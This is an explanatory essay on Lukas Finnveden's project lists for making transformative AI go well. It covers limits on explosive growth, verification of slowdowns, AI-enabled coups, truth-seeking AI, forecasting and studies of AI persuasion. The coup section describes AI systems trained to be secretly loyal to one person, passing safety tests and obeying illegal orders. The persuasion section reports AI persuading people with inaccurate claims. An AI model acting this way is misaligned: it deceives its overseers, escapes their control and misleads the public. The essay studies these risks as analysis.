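# Lukas Finnveden's project ideas for making transformative AI go well

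## What is the series, and why did it look beyond alignment?

*Project Ideas for Making Transformative AI Go Well* is a series of project lists by Lukas Finnveden, whose forum profile gives the author's job as research analyst at Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder. An introduction and four lists came out at the start of January 2024. The full title continues "Other Than by Working on Alignment". Alignment means making AI systems pursue what their developers intend. Much of the writing on the dangers of advanced AI treats it as the main problem, or the only one. Finnveden instead collected useful projects that people could do on other problems.

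The series uses a few other terms throughout. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. An intelligence explosion is a period of rapid, self-reinforcing progress that begins when AI does the research that improves AI. A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer, including AI systems that may have experiences or preferences that matter morally.

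The four lists cover five areas. One list is about governance during explosive growth, meaning economic and technological growth many times faster than today's. Finnveden's favourite project there is to write norms for how states and labs (the companies that develop frontier AI models) should act if an intelligence explosion looks possible. Another list is about epistemics, or how well people and institutions form true and well-considered beliefs. Finnveden's favourites there are an organisation that uses AI to investigate important questions, and laws against harmful AI persuasion. A third list is about the sentience and rights of digital minds, where Finnveden wanted someone to make existing ideas for what labs could do detailed enough to carry out easily. The last list covers both backup plans and cooperative AI. Backup plans are for worlds in which misaligned systems end up in power,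 but people might still have influenced what those systems are like. Cooperative AI is about helping AI systems, and people who use them, to bargain without waste or conflict. One project useful for both areas is to find out which traits of an AI system's personality are easy to influence and how they carry over to new situations.

The series includes only projects that would be especially valuable if transformative AI arrives within about ten years and that are not mainly about aligning or controlling AI. A footnote in the forum version, Finnveden (2024), *Non-alignment project ideas for making transformative AI go well*, also excludes projects mainly about engineered pandemics. Most of the projects would be worth doing even if aligned AI were guaranteed, though some would be most valuable if misaligned AI were inevitable.

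Finnveden said that few of the ideas were original. Most existed only as informal notes that needed more thought before anyone could start work on them, and Finnveden did not present the lists as complete. Tags such as "ML", "Advocacy" and "Forecasting" let readers search for work that suited their skills, and Finnveden invited anyone interested to get in touch.

### The argument for neglected topics

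Finnveden argues only briefly in the series that its topics are important, and refers readers to a memo from November 2023 for more. The memo began as a contribution to the Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting for people who build the community around effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. The organisers wanted to know how much of their community-building should go to AI safety specifically. In a comment on the memo, a fairly junior reader worried that thinking about such questions would never change anything, and asked for advice. Finnveden replied that a follow-up with more concrete projects would hopefully come soon. The series appeared about two months after the memo.

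In the memo, Finnveden judged the topics on three standard measures: importance (how much is at stake), neglectedness (how little work others do) and tractability (how much progress a given amount of work produces). The topics seemed comparable to alignment on importance, better on neglectedness, and very unclear but probably worse on tractability. The memo's worked example is the risk that human deliberation goes badly even without anything as blatant as an AI takeover. Finnveden thought it easy to defend the claim that 10% of the value of the future is at stake, and reasonable to go much higher. Finnveden estimated that effective altruists had spent less than ten full-time years on the problem in the context of very fast technological progress, and knew of no very relevant work outside the movement.

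Tractability is where one would expect the case to fall apart, since nobody knew how to make progress. Finnveden's answer rests on a rule of thumb that most problems lie within a hundredfold range of tractability. Here is how that helps. In the usual form of the framework, the value of one more year of work is roughly

importance × tractability ÷ work already done.

Suppose, for illustration, that two fields matter equally, but one has had 1,000 years of work and the other has had 10. An extra year of work then counts for a hundred times more in the smaller field, which would have to be a hundred times less tractable to cancel that advantage. If hardly any problem has a larger disadvantage in tractability than that, a large enough advantage in neglectedness is hard to cancel.

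Finnveden drew a more modest conclusion than this calculation would allow. With so little done, he thought most of the value of further work probably lay in learning how tractable the problem is, and finding out seemed worthwhile unless someone had a specific reason to expect failure. This seems right, but the memo covers the hundredfold range in a single line, and a topic near the bottom of that range is a poor choice unless it is extremely neglected. Neglect can also be a bad sign, if people have looked at a problem and found nowhere to start. The argument is good enough to justify some years of exploratory work, but not to justify redirecting a field.

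### Why not leave it to the machines?

The main objection is that if alignment succeeds, aligned AI can do all this work better than people can. On this view, there was little reason to spend scarce human hours on the rights of digital minds in 2024, because thinking would soon be abundant. Finnveden called this argument "pretty good" and noted that it could lower a problem's score for importance, tractability or neglectedness. It lowers importance if one counts only the part of the problem that cannot wait, tractability if later research will mostly settle the question anyway, and neglectedness if one counts the future labour of AI systems as well as past human labour. The memo's favourable score for neglectedness counts only work already done, so the case for starting now depends heavily on whether waiting is safe.

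Finnveden gave several reasons to think that solving alignment may not be enough. One is that problems could arise before AI is able to deal with them. For example, AI might become highly persuasive before it is any good at devising protections against persuasion. More generally, nobody knows how much AI will speed up each field, so for any given problem there is a real chance that AI speeds up the cause before the remedy.

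By 2026 researchers could begin to check this, because several groups had measured how well models judge research that has no answer key. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better of two AI safety research proposals from Claude Opus 4.6. Experienced researchers had scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only judgements that the researchers held with strong confidence and pairs whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that human researchers agree with the resulting labels 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are both at the frontier on general tests of AI agents, did about as well as chance.

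The samples are small, with error margins of about ten points either way, so the results are weak evidence about which model is best. The scores may also understate how good the models are. On 74 pairs whose proposals answered different prompts, Fable 5 reached 69%. If those 74 belong to the 92, it got only about four of the other 18 right, which looks more like one specific flaw than a general lack of judgement. Baig and colleagues have some evidence that when models compare two answers to the same question, they focus too much on how well each one answers it. More fundamentally, the test rewards agreement with human researchers, so a model with better judgement than theirs would lose marks for it.

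*IdeaTaste* (2026) shows the same weakness on a larger scale. It gives AI agents the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025, has them write proposals, and compares those proposals with the papers each community published in 2026. Across more than 90,000 proposals, the agents fell well short. They were better at finding the directions a community was working on than at turning them into the concrete approaches it later pursued.

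Tests of finished work avoid this difficulty, because an employer can judge whether the work is good enough. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own routine work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summed up the result as "not yet". Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on the scoring rubric. A month later Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models, some of them newer, met the standard Epoch expects of employees. The six included the top two models on Epoch's own index of AI capabilities.

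Work with measurable goals looks more promising. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI agents had reduced ten measurable alignment failures in small models. It took this as an early sign that automating this part of alignment work could soon be practical, but it had not tested whether the improvements would last through extensive further training.

So Finnveden's prediction of uneven progress has held up. Models do well on tasks whose results can be scored, but noticeably worse when they have to judge which question is worth asking, as many of the projects in the series require. None of these tests covers the ethics of digital minds or the design of international institutions, so applying their results to the series is an indirect inference. Baig and colleagues also think future models could close the gap. If models reach expert judgement within a year or two, starting a slow philosophical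 project today may achieve very little more than waiting would. Starting now gains more for a project on persuasion, or on how labs treat the systems they already have, because the harm could come before models improve that much.

Another reply is that there may be too little time. Finnveden wrote that even with excellent AI advice, the world's nations might be unable to agree on a form of global governance in under a month. Much of a later paper, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, is about how technology could speed up while people, legislatures and treaty talks do not. They ask the reader to imagine the technological change of 1925 to 2025 with everybody awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They also imagine the same century compressed into ten years, so that the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours and Kennedy has 20 minutes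 to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that some remedies, such as agreements to share power after very capable AI arrives, are feasible only if people work on them beforehand.

This is a better reply than the one about uneven abilities, because it would still hold if AI were superb at everything. But it applies only to treaties, laws and institutions, and is no reason to hurry with a research question that an AI system could answer in an afternoon. It also depends on governments using the head start well.

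Finnveden added that early work may get attention that later work would not, and that people's expectations about the future affect what they do now. They may join a coalition to secure a broadly acceptable outcome if they believe one is available, but grab for power to have some say if they have no idea what is coming. This is plausible, but the memo offers no evidence for it. Depending largely on who reads it, a vivid account of the stakes could instead persuade another government to race.

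The case for working on backup plans now is separate and easier to make. These plans matter only if alignment fails so badly that nobody can hand the research over to AI. In that case, no trustworthy AI would arrive later to take up the work, so waiting for one wouldn't help. The same is true of some work on cooperative AI.

Finnveden concluded that the case for leaving these problems to AI is not decisive, and that people should investigate further before settling the question. That still seems fair for the backup plans and for projects that need time for political work, but it has become harder to defend for pure research as AI models have improved.

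### Does AI takeover outweigh everything else?

The opposite complaint is that these topics are a distraction, because misaligned AI will probably take control and then nothing else will matter. Holden Karnofsky came close to this view in an earlier overview on the blog Cold Takes, *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)*. He discusses power imbalances, early uses of AI and new forms of life, but says that all of these "seem irrelevant" if misaligned AI defeats humanity.

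MacAskill and Moorhouse set out to rebut what they call the "all or nothing" view, on which humanity either fails at alignment and loses everything or succeeds and has AI solve the remaining problems. When they announced *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* online, one commenter objected that AI takeover was the default outcome, with a probability of about 90%. The commenter added that nobody had shown that aligning a superintelligence is possible even in principle, and that the only practical course was a global ban on building one.

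Moorhouse replied with an analogy to a wedding. A car crash on the way to the ceremony would undo all the other preparations, but no couple spends their whole budget on car safety. The commenter objected that crashes are unlikely, and suggested a different analogy in which the bride or groom is traveling to Mars and half the engineers on the guest list expect the trip to be fatal. Moorhouse agreed that takeover is far more likely than a car crash, but said the analogy was only meant to show that a threat to everything does not automatically deserve all the effort.

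The more useful part of the reply was a calculation showing that people's estimates of the chance of takeover affect how much they should value work against takeover far more than how much they should value other work. Suppose one person puts the chance of takeover at 60% and another at 1%, and that both kinds of work are equally tractable and neglected. Work against takeover matters in proportion to the chance of takeover, so the first person should value it 60 times as highly as the second does. Other work matters in worlds without takeover, which the first person considers 40% likely and the second 99%, so the first should value it about 0.4 times as highly.

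At the commenter's 90%, the same calculation makes work against takeover nine times as important as other work. A tenfold difference in neglect would outweigh that, and such a difference is possible when a topic has had under ten years of work. The calculation only holds if both kinds of work achieve something, and the commenter's main disagreement with Moorhouse is over that assumption. If only a ban can help, and a ban makes the other preparations unnecessary, then those preparations aren't worth doing, however neglected they are. But that argument also counts against most alignment research. It is a case for a ban, and people who expect alignment to be hard but possible have no reason to accept it. Moorhouse did call current efforts to prevent takeover "embarrassingly inadequate".

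This objection also applies less to Finnveden's series than to the 2025 paper, because the series includes backup plans for the worlds the commenter expects. Someone who thinks takeover is 90% likely should find these plans the most interesting items on the lists, provided that anybody can influence what a misaligned system turns out to be like.

### First reception

The series met with mild approval and little debate. A mirror of the EA Forum, the main discussion site for effective altruists, shows the introduction with a score of 66 and one comment, in which Alexandra Bos thanked Finnveden and added the series to a list of lists of project ideas. On LessWrong, a forum with many readers who work on AI risk, the only comment on the introduction recommended the commenter's own essays on when digital minds should have rights. Neither comment challenged the selection of topics or took up a project.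 The more substantial response came in early 2024, when another writer's list of non-alignment topics referred readers to Finnveden for governance, epistemics and ways of making bargaining safer.

Forethought, the research organisation behind the MacAskill and Moorhouse paper, later republished the series. Its edition keeps the release date of 3 January 2024 and has an update dated 20 May 2025, about two months after that paper came out.

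## How could governments and companies handle explosive growth?

In his governance list, also available as Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024), Finnveden treats the speed of progress as a danger in itself. New weapons, surveillance tools and methods of persuasion could all arrive within a few years, and whoever had them first might be able to overpower everyone else.

### Why growth might speed up so much

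Through most of history, more output fed more people, some of those people had useful ideas, and the ideas raised output again. Economists describe this loop with semi-endogenous growth models, in which progress depends on how many people do research and how hard new ideas are to find. A simple version is

growth rate of technology ∝ L^λ ÷ A^β

Here L is the number of researchers and A is the level of technology. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help, and β measures how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances. If L stays fixed, growth slows as A rises. If L rises in proportion to A, the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β), so growth accelerates if λ is larger than β.

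The loop weakened once economies began to grow faster than populations, because most of the extra output no longer produced extra inventors. Finnveden thinks AI could restore it. A company could spend its revenue on chips and run automated researchers on them, without waiting twenty years for new human researchers to grow up. Whether growth then explodes depends on λ and β, which are hard to estimate even when the researchers are human.

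Finnveden knew of no reassuring upper limit on how fast growth could be, and gave the example of a world economy that doubles in one year. That is 100% annual growth, roughly 30 times the current rate of about 3%. If technology sped up by the same factor, a century of ordinary progress would take just over three years. Compounding raises that figure slightly, since output growing at 3% a year increases about 19-fold in a century, and an economy that doubles every year needs a little over four years to do that.

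The bigger leap in this argument is from growth in output to progress in technology. Output could also double because robots built more of the same factories, without a century's worth of inventions. Finnveden does not claim to have shown that the inventions would follow, and the first project on the list is to examine the case for explosive growth, including the bottlenecks that might prevent it.

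### What could hold it back?

A small amount of slow work is enough to rule out a thirtyfold speed-up. Suppose AI does 90% of a research project instantly and the other 10% takes as long as before. The project then finishes ten times as fast, which is the most that speeding up that 90% can achieve. A thirtyfold speed-up requires the slow part to be less than about 3.3% of the original work. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) make the same general point about bottlenecks in *Science at the Frontier*, although 98% of the scientists who answered their survey expect AI to speed up discovery in their field.

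The part of research that AI doesn't speed up still looks large. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK, who said on average that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week. In a 40-hour week, that would raise output by about a fifth if the hours saved were as productive as the rest. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that about 44% had seen their main bottleneck move to later stages of research, such as physical experiments. Of the scientists who save time with AI, 46% spend more than a quarter of that time checking its output. The survey recruited through online panels, which may have attracted heavy users of AI, so the true time saved could be smaller.

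Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) includes scenarios, not forecasts, for how far AI could speed up research. According to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), research output in statistics and computer science would roughly double with current AI abilities and rise at most 15 or 16 times if AI did every step that isn't physical. Even the highest figure is about half of Finnveden's thirtyfold speed-up, and it applies to fields that need little laboratory work. It isn't an upper limit, though, because it leaves out robots that could run experiments.

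Growth in the wider economy has not exploded so far. Axios reported in November 2026 that the US economy had grown at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, helped by investment in AI. At that rate, output takes more than 16 years to double. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was only 2.1% higher than a year earlier. These figures can't refute the argument for explosive growth, which is about AI that does most research by itself, but they are evidence against the view that very capable models would transform the economy as soon as they appeared.

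Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that organisations and people will set the pace of change more than AI capabilities will. They criticise AI executives who predict a century of progress within a few years and ignore the obstacles. A new drug, for example, still has to go through years of clinical trials, however quickly AI finds it. Kapoor and colleagues don't treat these obstacles as permanent, and want researchers to ask whether drug testing could become faster. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, although expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers AI agents wrote in their first tests.

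This is a good reason to doubt that the whole economy will double in a year. It is less reassuring about the dangers on Finnveden's list, because the obstacles slow some technologies more than others. A cyberweapon doesn't need the trials and regulatory approval that a cancer drug does, and a government that feared a rival could waive most of the rules for its own military. Dangerous technologies could therefore arrive very quickly while average growth stayed modest, leaving the world with less of the wealth that might make the disruption bearable.

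Finnveden also worried that a persuasive case for explosive growth could backfire by encouraging governments and companies to race for it. But in early 2024, people might already have been in an unfortunate middle position, expecting AI to bring power but not the kind of growth that would frighten them. On balance, he thought it better for the world to see what was coming. That view is probably right today, because AI executives now publicly predict explosive growth, and if everyone else stayed silent, nobody would challenge the companies' account.

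### Rules for an intelligence explosion

Finnveden sketched several possible norms for who should be allowed to start explosive growth and how fast it should go, and asked others to work out the details, including whether a norm would do harm if only some countries followed it.

The most basic proposal is a ban on a "first strike". A company or country that started an intelligence explosion alone would gravely violate international norms, because success could leave every other country powerless. A country could start one only if somebody else already had, or if a majority of nations agreed that it was in everyone's interest. The ban would be hard to apply because an intelligence explosion has no clear starting point. AI takes over more and more of the research, and a company can always describe the next step as ordinary product development. The exception for countries responding to a rival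 is also risky, since a false alarm would give everyone permission to begin.

Finnveden suggested a stricter norm that would directly limit technological and economic growth to five times its 2023 rate. Output would then grow about 15% a year, doubling every five years, and a century of ordinary progress would take about twenty years. That is far faster than most countries have ever grown for long, but slow enough that legislatures and treaty negotiators could at least take part in managing it. GDP would be a poor measure for enforcing the cap, because statistical agencies publish it late and an intelligence explosion inside one company could go a long way before it affected national output. Governments would also have to divide the permitted growth between rich and poor countries, the kind of problem that has troubled climate talks for decades.

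Another proposal leaves the speed open and settles who decides. Once AI reached some agreed level of ability, the world would call a constitutional convention of 1,000 people, with seats in proportion to population. The first round would last a year. Delegates would use approval voting, in which each person votes for every option they find acceptable. With about 8.3 billion people in the world, one seat would represent about 8.3 million. India would get about 177 seats, China about 170 and the United States about 42. Iceland's population of roughly 400,000 would earn a twentieth of a seat, so small countries would have to share delegates. (If digital minds counted as population, whoever could copy them would control the seats.)

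This would be hard to achieve because the US government, whose country is home to the leading labs, would have to obey a body in which it held about 4% of the votes, just when it could gain most by ignoring it. Also, if technology advanced at thirty times the normal speed, a year of debate would be long enough for thirty years' worth of new technology to arrive, so the convention makes sense only if development slows down while the delegates talk.

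Finnveden's last proposal, which is much less demanding, is for countries to make promises early, even if nobody could fully enforce them. The US Congress might pass a law promising not to use powerful AI to violate other countries' sovereignty, whether by military force or by superhuman persuasion. It might also promise other countries a say in the future, or a default way to share resources. A later Congress could repeal the law, and Finnveden claimed only that it would make good behaviour somewhat more likely. This seems the easiest place to start, because politicians who doubt that an intelligence explosion will happen would give up little by agreeing.

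Explosive growth could also make it easier for countries to share the gains. If world output doubled every year for ten years, it would be 1,024 times as large, and a country with 1% of it would have about ten times the output of the whole world today. Finnveden wanted someone to describe such an outcome in convincing detail, so that people would see less reason to risk everything for sole control. The argument works on leaders who want wealth, but is much less persuasive to those who want to dominate a rival, because getting richer doesn't help them do that if the rival gets richer too.

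### Checking that others have slowed down

The first-strike ban, the speed limit and the convention all depend on verification. A government that slows down while a rival secretly carries on could end up powerless, so it has little reason to slow down on trust. Finnveden called designing such checks a big open problem. One possible approach was to make chips that cannot train AI models, so that limits on AI chips would not affect other uses. Another was monitoring strict enough for the US and China to rule out secret projects. Spying has detected large operations in the past, which gives some hope. Finnveden also asked whether rivals could share one international laboratory, like the physics centre CERN, despite the risk of leaks and sabotage.

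Chips are the easiest thing to count, since AI training needs so many of them. But a count would miss an intelligence explosion that came from better algorithms on chips a company already owned. To detect that, inspectors would have to know what the chips were doing. This is one reason to favor another of Finnveden's suggestions, testing how much AI systems speed up AI research and agreeing in advance what to do at each level of speedup.

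Almost three years later, these tools still had to be built. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises a strategy by the research organisation RAND for keeping America's options open on the way to superintelligence. Among other things, RAND wants the US to build technology that could verify potential agreements.

Politicians began proposing agreements in late 2026. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. The Prime Minister's Office said Britain would seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. This is close to the worry behind the first-strike ban, but a country could keep full human control of its AI and still start an intelligence explosion that leaves other countries powerless.

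A week earlier, Al Jazeera reported that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, wanted a global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. Such a framework would include far more countries than most AI agreements do, but his call doesn't settle how countries would vote or who could stop a project. Six countries and ten companies signed the more concrete Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, promising outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. According to The Next Web, it sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and neither the US nor China signed. It most resembles the weakly enforceable promises Finnveden describes, but lacks the two countries whose promises would matter most. None of these initiatives includes a speed limit, and there is no sign that they grew out of Finnveden's list.

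### Cheap weapons and watchful governments

Agreements between states would not help much if almost anyone could cause mass destruction. Technological growth tends to make products cheaper and more effective, and Finnveden expected the same of weapons. Better technology might protect people against pandemics, but it is hard to imagine a cheap defence against a nearby nuclear explosion. Governments would then have to keep people away from the materials or watch everyone who could build the weapon, which could be nearly the whole population.

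Finnveden hoped that better technology could make surveillance narrower. A monitoring system might detect whether someone is building a bomb and record nothing else, and citizens might be able to check that it did no more than the government claimed. Another idea is to track dangerous materials instead of people, but this fails if a weapon can spread purely as information. Finnveden found little thorough work on any of this. Checks on the government matter as much as the sensors, because the same system could help a leader find and silence opponents.

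### Could a few people use AI to seize power?

Finnveden saw two ways AI could make coups easier. In one, a small group at an AI company gains enough technology and intellectual labour to overthrow a government. The obvious remedy is strong government oversight, and Finnveden was willing to go as far as nationalising the labs.

The other way is through governments and armies themselves. A general who orders a coup today needs many people to go along with it, and any of them can refuse, whereas armed AI systems might obey. Even if developers had also trained these systems to follow the law, nobody could be sure what they would do when a commander's orders broke it, because the training might never have covered that case. Finnveden therefore wanted developers to decide in advance what AI systems should do when legitimate authorities disagree, and to stop small groups from retraining them. Opposition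 parties and foreign allies could get the right to audit military and government systems, provided they had the technical skill to use it and a way to check how developers had trained the models.

These remedies conflict, because nationalising a lab to prevent a company coup puts its models in the hands of government leaders who might attempt a coup themselves. Finnveden's advice had changed by 2025, when he co-wrote Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* with Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar. They warn against merging frontier AI development into a single project unless other risks make it necessary, and prefer partnerships with private companies to nationalisation.

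Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also warn about AI with secret loyalties, a danger that the 2024 list barely touched. Suppose a chief executive replaces most of the research staff with obedient AI systems. The executive could tell them to make the next generation secretly loyal to one person, and each generation could pass that loyalty on to the next. Years later, an army might buy descendants of these systems that pass every safety test, because the company understands hidden loyalties better than anyone who could inspect them. They note that a coup using such systems might not need a whole army, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough when they could stop other forces from intervening.

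Most of the researchers' safeguards spread power widely. No single person should command enough military AI for a coup, and large operations should need approval from several people. Armies should buy from several independent AI developers, so that no one developer could control everything through hidden loyalties. They also suggest off-switches that work without the AI's cooperation, independent audits for secret loyalties, and access to powerful models for legislators from all major parties. The researchers are more cautious about sharing military and hacking abilities, which could help terrorists.

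Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar accept that a leader strong enough to attempt a coup could first remove the safeguards. But they argue that some safeguards, such as contract terms between a government and a lab, need both sides' consent to change, and that many would-be dictators act only when an easy opportunity appears. They also hope that powerful people will support limits now, while nobody knows who will be in a position to seize power. That last argument gets weaker every year as the likely winners become easier to identify, so it favours making the rules early.

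Writing the rules is difficult as well. "Obey the law" is not sufficient, because a president and a court may disagree about what the law is. If AI systems follow the intentions of whoever wrote their instructions, the writers gain enormous power. If the systems defer completely to a court, the judges could use them to stage a coup. If they use their own judgement, they may accept a loophole that no human foresaw. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar have no general solution and recommend testing models on as many edge cases as possible, including absurd ones.

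### Questions that labs should have to answer

The 2024 list ends by proposing that someone write one long list of questions that labs should answer before an intelligence explosion, to force such decisions into the open. For example, what will a lab do if it finds that it could start an intelligence explosion alone, if control of its models would let someone stage a coup, or if the models have preferences that matter morally? Finnveden suggested starting with the situations that would be most worrying if the lab had never thought about them, and adding a possible answer to each. Once a problem is on a public list, a lab can't easily reject every proposed solution without offering its own. If labs ignore the list, anyone can ask the labs' models the questions and publish the replies.

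Some companies now publish documents about how their models should behave. In September 2026 Microsoft released a draft code of conduct for its own models. According to THE Journal, the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires models to accept shutdown, and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

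These are clear answers to some of the questions Finnveden had in mind, especially about what an AI system should do when a rule gets in its way. The coup cases are harder for a code that puts human control first, because the humans in them are fighting over control. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued in October that an authorised person should always be able to stop a model in the middle of a task, but during a coup both sides would claim to be that person.

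## How could AI help people find the truth and settle conflicts?

Finnveden's list on epistemics, on Forethought's site, is about getting advice from AI that people have good reason to believe, early enough to matter. Such advice would make it easier to decide whether a rival has really slowed down, or whether an AI system is safe to run. He thought most of the existential risk from misaligned AI comes from people underestimating a danger that turns out to be real, because very few people want AI to seize power. Later in 2024 he wrote that his estimate of the chance of AI takeover would more than halve if he expected people to have reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about it.

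### How AI could change what people believe

Finnveden hoped that developers could train AI systems to seek the truth and report it honestly, and that outsiders could be far more confident of this than they ever are about a human expert, whose mind nobody can inspect for an agenda. In some cases, this would take significant progress on alignment. Society can already agree on questions where the evidence is overwhelming, and using cheap AI labour to investigate might produce evidence that strong on much harder questions. Researchers can also control what an AI system has and hasn't seen. If it keeps giving the right answers to questions it hasn't seen before, that is evidence that it is both honest and good at investigating.

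Those tests seem the most valuable of the benefits, because without them nobody would know whether to believe in the others. But a system could answer thousands of test questions honestly and still mislead people on the few topics where its maker has something to gain.

Finnveden expected AI to become much better than humans at persuasion, partly because it could have more practice at conversation than any human. People's beliefs might then depend more on what those who control AI want than on what is true. He also expected people to let AI assistants choose what information reaches them. Someone might ask an assistant to block arguments for views they find reprehensible, and if one of those views is correct, they may never find out. Communities could pressure their members to set up such filters. A slower danger is that people with badly mistaken beliefs, who have tended to lose influence,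 could stay powerful if AI makes all the important decisions. Finnveden didn't know how much this tendency had mattered in the past, but he couldn't rule it out.

Besides the general case for not leaving problems to later AI, Finnveden gave reasons for acting early that are specific to this topic. Trust takes years to earn, and whoever earns it first may keep a lasting advantage. People may also accept a method more readily before they know its results. Two parties that disagree about immigration might both agree today to give weight to a careful AI investigation, since each expects to be proved right. Once the results are known, the losing party has a strong incentive to call the method biased.

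The argument is clever, but the agreement would be fragile, because a party that endorsed AI investigations in general can always find fault with the particular model whose findings contradict its position. The opportunity is also shrinking, because hundreds of millions of people now talk to chatbots every week, some of them about politics, and they are learning roughly what answers to expect.

### Forecasting with the future held back

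Finnveden's most detailed technical proposal is to sort training text by date. Suppose a developer trains a model only on text written before January 2020. Researchers ask it how likely various events of 2020 are, and compare its answers with what happened. A common measure is the Brier score,

(p − o)²

where p is the probability the model gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A model that gives 70% to an event that happens scores 0.09, while one that always answers 50% scores 0.25. The developer then trains the model on the text of 2020, researchers ask about 2021, and so on. By the end the model has had years of practice at predicting a future it hadn't seen, and the researchers know which ways of reasoning worked best.

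All this fails if the model can see information from after the forecast date. Suppose a model would average 0.20 on 100 questions by forecasting alone (lower scores are better), but stray documents reveal the answers to 20 of them. It then scores about zero on those 20, and its average falls to 0.16. The model looks like a better forecaster than it is, and researchers may credit the improvement to a method that had no effect.

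Finnveden returned to this problem in a follow-up, *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (August 2024). Dating text is difficult because a news article from 2019 may contain a correction from 2021. Danny Halawi and colleagues, who had built a forecasting system around a language model, avoided leaks by allowing only a few websites with reliable dates, which ruled out most of the web. Developers could also check whether an older copy of the web contains the page. Dating a page too late does little harm, because the model then has slightly less to read.

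Training in date order might also weaken a model, and discovering this during an expensive training run would be risky, so Finnveden wanted small trials early. Withholding a whole century of information from a model would be even harder, because so little older text exists that AI would have to write most of the training material. That AI would know about the present and could reveal it in the text.

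Even a perfect version of this would train models mainly on questions with clear answers. To prepare for forecasts more than a year ahead, Finnveden suggested experimenting with forecasts of one to twelve months. Researchers could learn which kinds of argument tend to be right, and a separate team could make the AI as subtly misleading as possible to see whether its users notice. The habits people learn from questions with known answers might then carry over to long-range forecasts, and perhaps even to ethics. Ethics is a big leap, because nobody can check afterwards whether the habits still worked.

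### Who would people believe?

One of Finnveden's favourite projects was an organisation that would use the best AI to investigate important questions. Even a good forecast is of little use if nobody trusts the forecaster, so the organisation would be modelled on GiveWell, which recommends charities and is trusted by many donors because it publishes its reasoning in enough detail for others to check. AI could make it affordable to produce similarly detailed research on social science, forecasting and technical questions in policy. But Epoch AI's tests in late 2026 showed that the best models still fell short of what a research organisation expects of its staff. For now, the new organisation would need skilled people to choose the questions and catch mistakes, so it would cost more than Finnveden hoped.

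He also proposed a non-partisan government agency that would use AI to advise on policy. The precedent is the Congressional Budget Office, which Congress set up in the 1970s to depend less on budget figures from the president's staff. An AI agency could similarly reduce a government's dependence on advisers built by AI companies or the executive. Its independence would matter most when it contradicted its funders, but they would also be most tempted to replace its leaders then.

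Both kinds of organisation need AI that outsiders can trust without taking a company's word for it. One approach is to have a model justify each answer at length, and well enough that the model's motives hardly matter. Another is for the developer to describe how it trained the model so that others can look for biases. Publishing all the data would reveal trade secrets and give inspectors more text than they could read. Constitutional AI, a method in which a short set of written principles guides much of the training, makes the training easier to describe because the developer can publish the principles. Auditors and whistleblower protections could then help check whether the description is true.

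How much this convinces anyone depends on who they are. A government with its own AI developers could repeat key experiments or even a whole training run, while a busy voter would have to rely on track records and on people they already trust. Finnveden wanted to work out what skills outside auditors would need, and to survey people about what would convince them. In the August follow-up he added that groups with different politics could each train their own truth-seeking AI and see whether the answers converge. That would be expensive, but it is probably the most convincing check of all, since a shared answer would be hard to blame on one side's bias. (They would have to avoid training on the same biased text.)

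### How dangerous is AI persuasion?

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI is already more persuasive than skilled people. They collected 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people across four experiments. In the main design, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change after a non-political chat.

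AI beat 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 percentage points, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and had paid time to prepare. It beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. After the AI coached the debaters, the gap was still 4.1 points. The gap disappeared only when the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as the debaters. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without this restriction and about 12 with it.

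In the last experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person, and canvassers raised them by about 7. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that we may learn little about real donations from gifts this small, which seems right. AI's effect on attitudes also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again 5 to 10 months later, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable.

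More worryingly, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people could barely tell when their partner was making things up. This is close to what Finnveden feared, and it supports his suggestion, which came from Tom Davidson, to train AI to point out arguments that would be equally persuasive whether the conclusion was true or false.

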